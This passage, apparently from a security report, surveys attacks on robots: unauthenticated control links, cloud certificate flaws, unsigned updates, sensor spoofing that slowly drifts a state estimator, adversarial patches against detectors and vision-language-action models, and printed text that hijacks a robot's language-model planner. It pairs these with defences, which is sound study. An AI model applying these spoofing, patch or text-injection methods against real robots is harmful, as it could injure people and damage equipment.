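- Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch its cameras, move it and trigger the emergency stop.
- Someone with a modified app could join a session unnoticed while the real operator was using the robot.
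- An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

Both advisories say that nobody had reported a solution. Modern Robotics & A.I. found the second advisory unchanged on 4 December 2026.

To prevent such attacks, the owner can pair the tablet with the robot over a cable so that both store a secret key. For each command, the tablet uses the key to calculate a short authentication code and adds a number that increases every time. The robot rejects commands with a wrong code, which stops forgery, and commands with an old number, which stops an attacker from replaying recorded commands. The robot should also show the operator every connected device and accept driving commands from only one at a time.

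If the robot accepts commands only from a paired tablet and that tablet breaks during a shift, nobody can drive the robot until someone pairs a replacement. The site therefore needs a physical stop button that works without a login. Authentication also cannot prevent an attacker from jamming or blocking the link, so the robot needs to respond safely when it loses the connection.

### The cloud account

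A cloud service can identify a device correctly and still give it too many permissions. Each Shark robot vacuum had a certificate that proved its identity to the company's cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that the service did not restrict each certificate to its own vacuum. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted a certificate from one vacuum and used it to control another, including its camera. He tested this only on vacuums he had bought.

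Over 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one cloud region, and 673,816 of those vacuums (44%) answered a test message. An answer shows that a vacuum was reachable, not that he had taken it over. The security tester Edwin Shuttleworth calls the case a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). Tokay0 first reported the flaw on 1 March, and SharkNinja, the maker, fixed it on 20 July 2026 by changing its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything.

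Energize Lab, which makes small companion robots called Eiliko, exposed what appeared to be its whole active fleet of 68,000 robots. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations. He also changed the memory of a reporter's robot, which then told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident. Azdoufal said an attacker could do the same to every robot at once, but he demonstrated it on only one. The company would not answer questions, so it is unclear whether it has fixed the problem.

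The main remedy is for the maker's service to check, for every request, who is asking and whether that person or device has rights over this particular robot. The extra checks take some computing time and make it harder to share a robot between colleagues. The owner can add a second login step, remove former employees' accounts and give most staff permission to watch the robot but not drive it. None of these measures would have protected a Shark owner, because the attack did not use the owner's account. A server on the customer's own site, which ANYmal supports, avoids dependence on the maker's cloud but gives the customer another computer to maintain.

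#### Data that a robot sends to its maker

A robot's cloud connection can also reveal information even without a break-in. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, writing for Alias Robotics, recorded a Unitree G1's traffic for ten minutes in September 2025. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes to remote servers without notifying the operator. The reports covered the battery, orientation, joint forces and temperatures, running programs and computer load.

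The paper also calls the G1 a "covert surveillance node", which goes further than this evidence. Camera, microphone and LiDAR data were available on the robot's internal network, but the researchers could not confirm that the robot sent any of it to its maker. They also measured about a million bits a second on the main connection, but a 4.5-kilobyte report every 300 seconds accounts for an average of only about 120 bits a second. The difference might be a short burst or data that they did not decode.

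*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech robotics institute CIIRC, notes that the public evidence rests mainly on two 2025 studies from Alias Robotics, and that nobody has repeated them at scale across software versions. Alias Robotics also sells robot security. Its researchers told Unitree about their findings before publishing but do not mention a fix, so a cautious owner would record the robot's traffic and block connections it does not need.

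### Software updates

The Spot robot checks the signature on each update before installing it, but the base stations of some Ecovacs vacuums accepted updates without checking them. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says an attacker could send a malicious update over the connection between vacuum and base station. The Wi-Fi key for that connection was easy to work out from the vacuum's serial number. Ecovacs had released fixes for all affected devices by 10 July 2025, and CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws.

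Signed updates prevent this in several steps:

1. The maker calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the update file.
2. The maker signs the hash with a private key.
3. The robot calculates the hash again and checks the signature with the maker's public key, which it already holds.
4. The robot rejects versions older than its current one, so an attacker cannot reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw.
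5. Each time it starts, the robot checks its installed software in the same way. This can catch changes that someone made through a socket.

The public key can be the same in every robot because it only checks signatures and cannot create them. The private key needs much stronger protection because a thief could use it to sign an update for the whole fleet. Makers can keep the private key in a dedicated device that is not connected to the internet and require two employees to approve each signature, although this slows down urgent fixes. If robots reject old versions, an owner cannot simply go back when a new version makes the robot stumble.

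A signature proves who released an update but not that the update is safe. If someone tampers with a component before the maker adds it, the maker will sign the tampered software. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) counted 74.7 million downloads of ready-made ROS software images, of which about 7.6 million (10.2%) came from outside the major verified publishers. The study does not suggest these images are malicious, but it shows how many robot developers could receive a bad one. Sabouri also cites a 2025 demonstration of a supply-chain attack on SROS2 itself. Makers can reduce the risk by using fixed versions of components from known publishers and reviewing each change, which takes staff time.

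### A separate network for the robot

Owners cannot repair a maker's software, and about half of the robot flaws in the new public database have no confirmed fix. They can still limit who is able to reach the robot. CIIRC recommends treating a humanoid as an untrusted device on its own section of the network, and the same method suits the inspection robot:

1. Put the robot and its tablet on a section that office computers and visitors' phones cannot join.
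2. Block all traffic into and out of that section.
3. Record which connections the robot attempts when it starts and during a normal patrol.
4. Allow only those it needs, such as reports to the cloud account and downloads from the update server.
5. Keep a log of the traffic, and investigate new destinations.

The rules need continuing upkeep. If the maker moves its update server to a new address, updates will fail until someone changes the rules. CISA recommends a VPN for remote access but warns that VPNs can themselves have flaws.

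CIIRC also considers keeping the robot offline, which gives the strongest protection against data leaks. The owner then loses remote control and automatic updates, so known flaws may remain unpatched for longer. Another option is to modify the robot's software to remove unwanted connections, but this requires specialist staff and voids the G1's warranty.

A separate network would have kept an intruder on the office Wi-Fi away from the Go2's open topic and the Vision 60's control page. It would not have blocked the G1 attack, which began over Bluetooth, or an attack on a Vision 60 through its mobile data connection. The Shark commands came through the cloud connection that the vacuums needed for normal use, so a firewall that allowed the vacuums to work would also have let the commands through.

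### What prevention leaves open

An intruder who steals a valid password or certificate looks like an authorised user. A second login step makes a stolen password less useful, but it does not help if the intruder takes a tablet that is already logged in. Short-lived credentials limit how long an intruder can use them, but they must be renewed more often and may expire during a patrol.

Insiders have legitimate access, so a contractor who is allowed to change the robot's route can send it somewhere dangerous without breaking any access rule. The owner can limit each person's permissions and require a second person to approve risky changes, but the people who maintain the robot will still need access to it.

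Makers also cannot patch flaws they do not know about. An attacker could have found the Go2's messaging flaw before Laflamme and Peng did. Intrusion detectors are partly a response to this problem.

Other attacks, such as a false satellite signal or a laser pulse aimed at the LiDAR, bypass the network and enter through the robot's sensors. The sensor's driver then publishes the false reading with a valid certificate, and SROS2 encrypts it and delivers it intact to the state estimator.

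## How false sensor readings steer a robot

Encryption does not help against false signals, because the reading is already wrong when it leaves the sensor. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) explain that the attack is very hard to recognise because the attacker uses the sensor's own physical channel without tampering with the sensor or its digital data.

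Cryptography could help only if the radio, light or sound itself carried proof of its origin. Satellite operators could add such proof to their signals. According to *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020), this would stop attackers from inventing signals, but it would require changes to satellites and receivers, and attackers could still record and replay genuine signals. Some newer LiDARs vary their pulses so that they can recognise the reflections. An IMU has no such option because it measures the movement of tiny parts inside it, and movement cannot carry a signature.

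### How attackers fool each sensor

Two reviews cover attacks that researchers have carried out on real sensors. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) draws on 71 papers about cars, drones and automated guided vehicles. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rates attacks by range, cost, size and the knowledge they require. The figures in the table come from these reviews, except for the LiDAR result, which comes from *SLAMSpoof* (2025).

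| Sensor | Weakness | Distance | Equipment cost | Result on real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS | Receiver locks on to a stronger false signal | 40 m | From a few hundred dollars | Misled car navigation; forced drones to land |
| LiDAR | Sensor accepts laser pulses from another source | Up to the sensor's own range, often 100 m | Over $1,000 | Position errors above 4.2 m on ground vehicles |
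| Camera | Strong light blinds it; projected patterns mislead it | Over 10 m | From under $100 | Made a drone follow a moving pattern |
| IMU | Sound shakes its moving parts | 7.7 m | $100 to $1,000 | Brought down a drone |
| Ultrasonic | Sensor accepts a false echo | 2 m | Under $100 | Made cars detect obstacles that were not there |

A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from several satellites. If an attacker transmits stronger imitations of these signals, the receiver locks on to them and calculates the position the attacker has chosen. Sabouri lists four ways to use this against a robot: gradually bend its route, make it overshoot a waypoint, make it take a wrong turn, or make it register its arrival too early. The last could make the inspection robot photograph one pump and file the picture under another.

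Spoofing has affected ships outside the laboratory. Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels. This count, now years old, shows that spoofing happens on a large scale. It is little help in estimating how often a robot at a factory elsewhere would encounter it.

Early attacks on LiDAR had to match the sensor's timing so that a false pulse arrived exactly when a reflection from a chosen distance would have. Newer sensors randomise their timing and give their pulses a recognisable pattern. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of these attacks, reports that an attacker can still hide real objects from these sensors by sending a rapid stream of pulses, which does not need to match their timing. Hiding a person from a robot is more dangerous than creating a false wall, because the robot would probably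 stop for the wall.

The same survey describes PLA-LiDAR, an experiment that tested whether such attacks are feasible on a road when the attacker's vehicle and the target are both moving. Movement makes the attack harder because the laser has to stay on a small sensor, so a robot that stops in front of the same gauge every morning is an easier target.

False laser points can also corrupt the robot's estimate of its own position by spoiling the match between a scan and the stored map. *SLAMSpoof* ranks points in the surroundings by how much that matching depends on them, and uses the ranking to choose where to attack from. In tests on ground vehicles, it caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, greater than the width of a typical road lane, in all three popular localisation programs it targeted.

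Attacks of this kind often failed in places with many distinctive shapes, because enough genuine points remained for a correct match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame much of that difficulty by changing the shape of the false points and moving them over time, and it succeeded far more often in city streets and indoors. The pipes and tanks of an industrial site therefore protect the inspection robot less than the earlier results suggested.

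**Cameras.** A cheap, hand-held bright laser can overload a camera from more than 10 metres away, although keeping the beam on the lens usually takes a fixed mount. Blinding a camera removes information but gives the attacker little control over where the robot goes. Light can also be used to steer some drones, which hold their position by watching the ground for sideways drift. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, researchers projected a moving pattern on to the ground, and the drone followed it to cancel a drift that did not exist. Printed patches exploit what an image model has learned and leave the camera itself working correctly.

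Most robots use inertial measurement units (IMUs) that sense movement with microscopic masses on springs. Sound at the right pitch makes a mass vibrate, and the sensor reports the vibration as movement. The attacker needs to know the right pitch for that model of sensor, and the sound has to be about 110 decibels at its source, so people nearby would probably hear it if its pitch is within the range of human hearing.

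The two reviews differ on the range of sound attacks. Xu and colleagues give 37.58 metres with a powerful acoustic device, while Xiao and colleagues give 7.7 metres as the longest range demonstrated against any sensor other than a microphone. The shorter figure is safer for planning, and even at that range someone could attack from the other side of a fence.

**Ultrasonic sensors** measure distance by timing echoes, and an attacker can supply a false one. The range is only about two metres. The inspection robot has no ultrasonic sensors, but a false echo would make machines that use them for parking or docking stop for an obstacle that isn't there.

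### Signals a sensor was never meant to receive

The sound attack on the IMU exploits what Xiao and colleagues call an "out-of-band" weakness, in which a sensor responds to a signal outside its intended purpose. They divide these weaknesses into two types. An out-of-range signal is the kind of energy the sensor is designed to measure, but at a strength or frequency it is not meant to pick up, such as ultrasound that a microphone turns into an audible command. A cross-field signal is a different kind of energy, such as a laser that moves a microphone's membrane or sound that shakes an IMU.

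Ordinary electronics can turn these disturbances into believable readings. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and something makes it vibrate 1,001 times a second. Each reading catches the vibration at a slightly later point in its cycle, so the data show a slow sway of one cycle a second, an effect called aliasing. A filter before the analog-to-digital converter should remove these vibrations, but real filters let some of a strong signal through.

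Robot makers often cannot look up these weaknesses. Factories mostly test how accurately sensors measure their intended signals, and Xiao and colleagues found that data sheets usually omit how sensors respond to other signals. Standard tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies.

Many of the attacks are also impractical outside a laboratory. Those that use radio waves often work only within a metre and need bulky equipment that can cost more than $10,000. Interference sent along a cable travels further, in some tests more than 10 metres. An attacker could send it through the inspection robot's charging dock, but only while the robot is plugged in and standing still. If the robot calibrates its sensors while charging, it could still start its next patrol with miscalibrated sensors.

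### From a false reading to the motors

A false reading matters when it changes what the robot does. For position, it does so through the state estimator, which updates its guess each time a reading arrives:

new estimate = prediction + K × residual

The estimator corrects its prediction by adding a fraction, K, of the residual, which is the gap between the sensor reading and the prediction. In the most common type of estimator, K is called the Kalman gain. If K is 0, the reading has no effect, and if K is 1, the reading replaces the prediction. The estimator recalculates K as it runs, raising it when the prediction is uncertain and lowering it when the sensor is noisy.

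Suppose the inspection robot is walking along a straight path, K is 0.1, and GNSS readings arrive five times a second. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no noise and no other sensor corrects the position. An attacker makes each reading fall 0.5 metres to the right of the prediction:

- each reading shifts the estimate by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 metres;
- five readings a second shift it by 0.25 metres a second;
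- after a minute, the total is 15 metres.

The attacker has to keep the residual at 0.5 metres throughout. If the false position stayed 0.5 metres to one side of the true one, the estimate would move 0.20 metres in the first second and then more slowly, and its error would never exceed 0.5 metres.

The robot's position estimate shows a drift to the right, so the planner steers left to get back on the path. If the steering keeps pace with the false drift, the estimate stays close to the path while the real robot moves 15 metres to the left of it. Shen and colleagues describe the same effect in self-driving cars, where the error in the estimate and the physical error are equal in size and opposite in direction.

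The planner, walking controller and motors all respond correctly to the false position, so an engineer who checked each one separately would find no fault. Obstacle detection may stop the robot before it hits a wall, but a robot without a separate check for drops could walk off the edge of a loading dock.

Estimators commonly reject readings that are too far from the prediction, so a patient attacker keeps the residual small enough to be accepted. PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, divides the size of the residual by an allowed limit and ignores the reading if the result exceeds 1, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025).

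False IMU readings affect the motors more directly, through the walking controller's balance corrections. Xiao and colleagues explain that this kind of feedback can overcompensate for a false tilt, so that the stabiliser itself shakes the machine. Errors in the measured rate of rotation are especially harmful because the robot adds up these measurements to find its heading, so the errors accumulate. Feedback also gives some protection, because flight controllers hardly respond to most sound-induced wobbles faster than about five cycles a second. It is less clear whether the same wobbles would have as little effect on a walking robot, because it has to place its feet at particular moments and neither review covers legged machines.

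### Mapping the routes from sensor to action

False readings of position and balance are two ways to steer a robot, and Xu and colleagues tried to list them all. They diagrammed twelve functions that robotic vehicles commonly contain, such as object detection, localisation and route planning, then traced every path from a sensor through those functions to the motion controller, finding 44. They then asked which spoofing techniques could corrupt each path and found 103 attack routes. Earlier researchers had carried out 26 of these, leaving 77 unexplored.

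Some false readings can affect the control loop twice, first by changing where the robot looks and then by changing what it does. In one published example, a false satellite position makes a car look for a traffic light in the wrong part of its camera image, so it drives through a red light even though the camera works perfectly. The inspection robot has a similar weakness if it uses its position to decide where to point its camera, because a position error of a metre could put the neighbouring gauge in the picture.

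The 77 routes are possible rather than proven attacks. Xu and colleagues judged that many could use techniques that already worked elsewhere. For another 36, they built two prototypes, one that shifts the apparent position of a moving vehicle in LiDAR data and one that shifts the robot's estimate of its own position. They tested these with recorded data and localisation software, which provides much weaker evidence than a test on a moving machine. The list has still been a useful guide to later attacks. It included LiDAR attacks on a vehicle's estimate of its position as an unexplored threat, and *SLAMSpoof* later demonstrated one on real vehicles.

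The map leaves out jamming. It also leaves out robots in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into movement, because such robots were mostly research projects in 2022. Of the 48 attacks in the review, 38 targeted cars, so the evidence is thinnest for machines like the inspection robot.

### Does combining several sensors solve the problem?

Combining sensors ought to help. Suppose the robot in the earlier example also has a LiDAR that correctly measures its position five times a second, also with K = 0.1. Each false GNSS reading still pushes the estimate 5 cm to the right, but each LiDAR reading removes a tenth of the total error. Once the error reaches 50 cm, each LiDAR reading removes 5 cm, which cancels the push from the false GNSS reading, so the drift stops at half a metre instead of reaching 15 metres.

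Shen and colleagues tested this idea on the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which combines GNSS, LiDAR and an IMU and is normally accurate to about 5 cm. They searched for the most harmful false GNSS readings possible in each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive. In 76% of the stretches, even the best attack could not cause the 0.895-metre error needed to push a car off a local road. In artificial data without sensor noise, the largest error was under 8 cm.

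In 14% of the stretches, however, the error passed two metres and grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over, and it develops as follows:

1. Noise or a poor match with the map makes the LiDAR's position uncertain.
2. The estimator raises K for GNSS, so false readings move the estimate further.
3. The estimate moves so far that the correct LiDAR readings look like errors.
4. The estimator rejects them, and nothing pulls the estimate back.

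The safeguard against bad readings therefore excludes the good ones. An attacker cannot see when the estimator is uncertain, but can apply a small false offset, watch for unusual swerving, and increase the offset when the car swerves. Given two minutes, this method pushed the estimate far enough to take the car off the road in 98% of attempts on Apollo's own recording, and into the oncoming lane in 97%. Random false positions did so in 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, respectively.

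Those success rates overstate what an attacker could expect, because they use the settings that worked best on each recording, which nobody would know in advance. When the team chose settings based on other drives, the rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The team tested the attack on recordings and in a simulator rather than on a real car, because of the cost and the legal limits on transmitting false satellite signals.

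Ordinary robots may be more vulnerable. Shen and colleagues also tested two fusion designs for general robotics, one of them developed for drones. Random false positions were enough to cause an off-road error in more than 95% of attempts on both. Even without an attack, the designs' position estimates could be off by more than a metre on the same drive, which the team took as a sign of instability. A small robot maker that adapts free software may end up with a system more like these than like Baidu's carefully tuned version.

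#### Later attacks

In *The Ghost Navigator*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that K for GNSS rises as a vehicle accelerates, so the same false signal has a greater effect then. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, had found no significant link between the car's motion and take-overs. By timing their attack to acceleration or steady cruising, Zhang's team caused off-road errors in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for the 2020 method under the same conditions. The average time needed fell from 20.2 to 16.6 seconds.

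They also tried the attack on a real autonomous vehicle at 1 to 4 metres a second, a range that includes the inspection robot's walking speed, and the vehicle hit the kerb. This is the most direct evidence that an attack on fused localisation can cause a physical collision, but the team inserted the false GNSS data in software because transmitting it was illegal. A real attacker would also have to take over the receiver by radio and keep the signal accurate while following the target.

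According to the project page for *The Ghost Navigator*, K for GNSS is lower when a vehicle is stationary or slowing down. An inspection robot stops at every gauge and sets off again, so it accelerates often but briefly. Neither team tested whether such short bursts of acceleration are enough.

An IMU check alone is not enough to prevent GNSS spoofing. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) used a second IMU to get information about the target's motion, matched their false GNSS values to it, and inserted them into a fused estimate undetected.

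#### When the attacker chooses the dominant sensor

Attackers can also target sensors other than GNSS. In any system that fuses sensor data, one sensor has the most influence at a given moment, and an attacker who can reach it may not need to fool the others. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review that traces attacks from the sensor to the final accident, describes how false LiDAR data make the vehicle's estimated position drift if LiDAR dominates the fusion. Hiding an object from the LiDAR leads to a collision only if LiDAR dominates, the attack continues without long breaks, and the object is close to the vehicle. The Spot robot in the mine had no satellite signal underground and navigated by LiDAR and IMU, so it would have depended heavily on its LiDAR.

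False readings can also distort an estimate of tilt, which matters most to a robot that has to balance. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment on a system that calculates its tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. False data from one of the three sensors was enough to change the combined result.

Extra sensors help most when one attack cannot reach them all. Two different models of IMU usually resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone is unlikely to cause false readings in both, whereas two IMUs of the same model may fail together. Interference through a shared power cable can reach every sensor connected to it.

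Before publishing, Shen and colleagues warned 29 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles. By January 2021, 17 had begun to investigate and one had started work on a fix, according to Synced (2021). Defences for four-legged robots are less advanced. A survey cited by Sabouri describes combining GNSS, IMU and LiDAR as the most promising defence against satellite spoofing, but found no version built for legged robots.

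## How attackers manipulate a robot's learned models

A robot can misinterpret a scene even when its camera captures it accurately, because a trained model has to interpret the image. Without tampering with the camera, attackers can place something in the scene that the model misreads, such as a printed pattern or a line of text. Others tamper with the model during training.

### Searching for the worst input

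An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a learned model gives a wrong output. Finding one is a search problem. Take an image x, a model f and the correct answer y, and let L measure the model's error. The attacker looks for the change d that solves:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with no pixel changing by more than e

The limit e keeps the change hard to notice. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and e is 0.01, no pixel may change by more than 1% of the full range.

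Random guessing would take far too long, so the attacker calculates a gradient, which shows how quickly the error would rise if each pixel became brighter. Engineers use the same mathematics to train the model, but they hold the images fixed and adjust the model to reduce its error. The attacker holds the model fixed and adjusts the image to increase it:

1. Calculate the gradient for the current image.
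2. Make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the error.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than e from its original value.
4. Repeat until the output is wrong.

Suppose a simple model classifies a photograph of a pressure gauge. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, either +0.02 or −0.02, and adds up the results. A positive total means "normal" and a negative total means "too high". In this photograph the pressure is too high, and the total is −1. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens the others by the same amount. The change to each pixel adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the total, so all 10,000 changes together add 2. The total rises to +1 and the output changes to "normal", although a person would hardly see a difference in the photograph.

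Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as deliberate changes do. A model can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail against a deliberate change.

This search requires white-box access, meaning a copy of the model, including its weights. The attacker also has to insert the altered image between the camera and the model, and anyone who can do that probably controls the robot's computer already. Such small changes also often fail against some robot models. In simulations for *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language-action models, a standard gradient search succeeded in only 17% of attempts against OpenVLA, a freely available model of this type, while three attacks that used patches succeeded in 94% to 100%.

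### Why printed patches work

An attacker without access to the robot's systems has to alter the scene itself, where a 1% difference in brightness would be lost. A printed pattern looks larger or smaller as the robot moves, and viewing it at an angle distorts it. Sunlight and shadow alter its colours, printers cannot reproduce every shade, and lenses blur fine detail.

An adversarial patch avoids these problems because it is limited in area but not in colour. The attacker can use strong contrasts, which remain visible despite blur and poor light. The attacker also designs the patch to work from many views by maximising the model's average error over a range of simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, a method called expectation over transformation.

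Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made a patch from a grid of 50 × 50 coloured cells. Each cell has a red, green and blue value, so they had 7,500 numbers to choose. They adjusted these numbers in 8,000 rounds while randomly varying the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast. They also calculated how the patch would look from two cameras as a 25 cm square, leaving out any part that an object would hide.

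Simple image processing does little to stop adversarial patches. In simulations reported in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a patch attack made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of its tasks. Blurring the images reduced the failure rate only to 80.2%, and compressing them reduced it to 79.2%.

### Hiding people from a detector

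Printed patches can hide a person from a camera-based detector. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a pedestrian was filmed from a vehicle moving at about 7 km/h (1.9 m/s), slightly faster than an ANYmal robot walks. When the pedestrian held a blank sheet of A4 paper, the detector recognised a person with a confidence above 0.9. When the pedestrian wore a printed patch of the same size on their chest, it detected no one. The paper calls this a simple test whose conditions could not be strictly controlled, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

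*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) covers more detectors, including seven common designs, but its measurements come from adding patches to existing photographs. The patch was most effective against the design used to create it, so an attacker benefits from knowing which detector a robot uses. That may not be hard to guess, because many developers start from the same free models.

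These patches work only against cameras. A LiDAR would still measure the distance to the person's body, and a robot that finds obstacles by fixed geometric rules, as the Spot in the mine did, would still stop. The danger is greater with a robot that relies on cameras alone, or one that slows down only when its camera model detects a person.

### Making a walking robot fall

An attacker can search for harmful values of a walking controller's inputs, such as the robot's orientation and speed commands, in the same way as they can search for harmful pixels in an image. The attacker also has to search for the right moment, since a walking robot is easiest to topple in mid-step.

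In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to choose disturbances, running it against the walking controller in simulation and rewarding it for making the robot fall. They limited it to realistic disturbances: speed commands of up to 0.5 m/s, orientation errors of up to 3° and forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet. Each could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 20 milliseconds.

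The researchers attacked an ANYmal controller that had helped a team win a US government contest for underground robots. On the real robot, they altered only the commands and the orientation estimate. On flat ground, the robot stayed upright with orientation errors of up to 2°. It lost its balance when the errors reached 3°, and an automatic stop prevented it from hitting the floor. The margin is narrow, since the robot's state estimator was sometimes wrong by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor without any attack.

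In simulation, no single kind of disturbance could make a robot using this controller fall, but any two together could. The attacking network also learned to use the surroundings, turning the robot towards the edge of a staircase before making it fall.

Ordinary testing missed such weaknesses. In simulation, the team ran four standard push tests on a simpler controller, and the robot never fell in 1,000 trials. The trained attacker made it fall every time with forces no larger. The team then gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, the fastest in an average of 4.0 seconds. A trained attacker with similar limits took 1.38 seconds.

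To use this method against the inspection robot, an attacker would need a copy of its walking controller to practise on, and would have to alter its speed commands and its estimate of its own tilt while it walked. Forging commands is easy if ROS 2 security is off, but altering the tilt estimate would require control of the state estimator or an attack on the IMU. Anyone with that much access could probably do harm more simply by steering the robot off a ledge. The study is therefore mainly useful to engineers, who can use the method to find a controller's weak points and retrain it.

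### Attacks on vision-language-action models

In a vision-language-action model, misreading an image can directly cause a wrong movement. Most tests have used robot arms that pick up and move objects on a table.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest measurements on hardware. They printed an 18 cm patch and placed it facing a fixed camera above an arm controlled by OpenVLA. The arm attempted two tasks, moving a bottle into a pot and a toy tiger between bowls, 50 times each with and without the patch. Designing such a patch requires the opening images of a run, the model's gradients, and its attention maps, which show how strongly the model links each word of the instruction to each part of the image. The patch draws attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm towards sharp turns.

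An attacker may have much less information than that. There are two main ways to attack a model without seeing inside it:

- **Querying the model.** The attacker submits images with slightly different patches, records the movements that the model outputs, and keeps adjusting the patch in the direction that works best. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, did this with an image generator, which made the patches look like ordinary pictures. The attacker needs a way to send images to the model and read its output, for example by buying the same robot.
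- **Transferring a patch.** The attacker designs a patch on a model they do have and hopes that it also works on the target. Liu and colleagues designed theirs on a model called FastWAM and tested it on four others. They chose patterns that changed FastWAM's internal data as much as possible just before it produced a movement, without aiming for any particular wrong movement. An earlier transfer attack, in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), was far less effective against π0, a widely studied robot model.

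The table shows the share of tasks that the robot completed:

| Attack | Target and setting | Attacker's access to the target | No patch | Harmless patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA, real arm, bottle | Gradients and attention maps | 72% | Not reported | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA, real arm, toy | Gradients and attention maps | 58% | Not reported | 8% |
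| Han and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulation | Gradients | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| Han and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulation | Output movements only | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14% |
| Liu and colleagues | π0, simulation | None | 93% | 76% | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | None | 96% | 88% | 49% |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | π0, simulation | None | 92% | Not reported | 86% |

The "harmless patch" column matters because any unfamiliar object in view can confuse these models. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a patch of random colours alone reduced π0's success from 93% to 76%. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that OpenVLA's failure rate with an attack patch was about 75 percentage points higher than with a clear scene, but 53 points higher than with random noise. Wang and colleagues do not report testing a harmless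 patch on the real arm, so some of the drop from 72% to 12% may not be due to the design of their pattern.

A patch's position affects how often the robot fails, too. In Liu and colleagues' tests, π0 completed 24% of its tasks when the patch was directly under the object the robot had to handle, and between 50% and 77% when the same patch was at one of three fixed spots on the table. An attacker can also use position to choose which part of a task fails. When the team put the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the robot still handled the first one correctly in 87% of the failed runs.

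These differences in set-up make it hard to say how much transfer attacks have improved. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* to their own source model, patch size and position, it cut π0's success to 49%, compared with 86% in the original study. Much of the apparent progress between 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from where the patch is placed and which model the attacker uses to develop it.

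How a model represents movements may also affect how easy it is to fool. *AttackVLA* found OpenVLA the most vulnerable of three models and π0-FAST, a variant of π0, the most robust. It suggests that OpenVLA's weakness comes partly from the simple way it divides each movement into fixed steps. But a model that resists one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to others. Han and colleagues included π0-FAST in their tests and report that their attack succeeded at least 79.3% of the time in every setting they evaluated.

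Three-dimensional objects can also work. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a textured ball 3 cm wide reduced the average task success of π0 and another model, RDT, by 31% to 40%.

It is unclear how well these results apply to a walking inspection robot. Its cameras move constantly, while Wang and colleagues kept both camera and patch still. Printed patches also worked on real arms in tests by Liu and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, but most of those two groups' measurements come from simulation. An inspection robot with a separate planner, like the Spot in the mine, does not use this kind of model to move.

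### Text that a robot reads as an instruction

Some robots use a language model to plan their tasks. If the model accepts both images and text, it may also read signs, labels and posters in the camera's view, and it cannot reliably distinguish the robot owner's instructions from words that happen to be in the scene. An attacker can print a command and leave it where the robot will see it, which security researchers call command hijacking, or CHAI. The attacker needs a line of sight and some idea of how the model responds to text, but does not have to log in to the robot.

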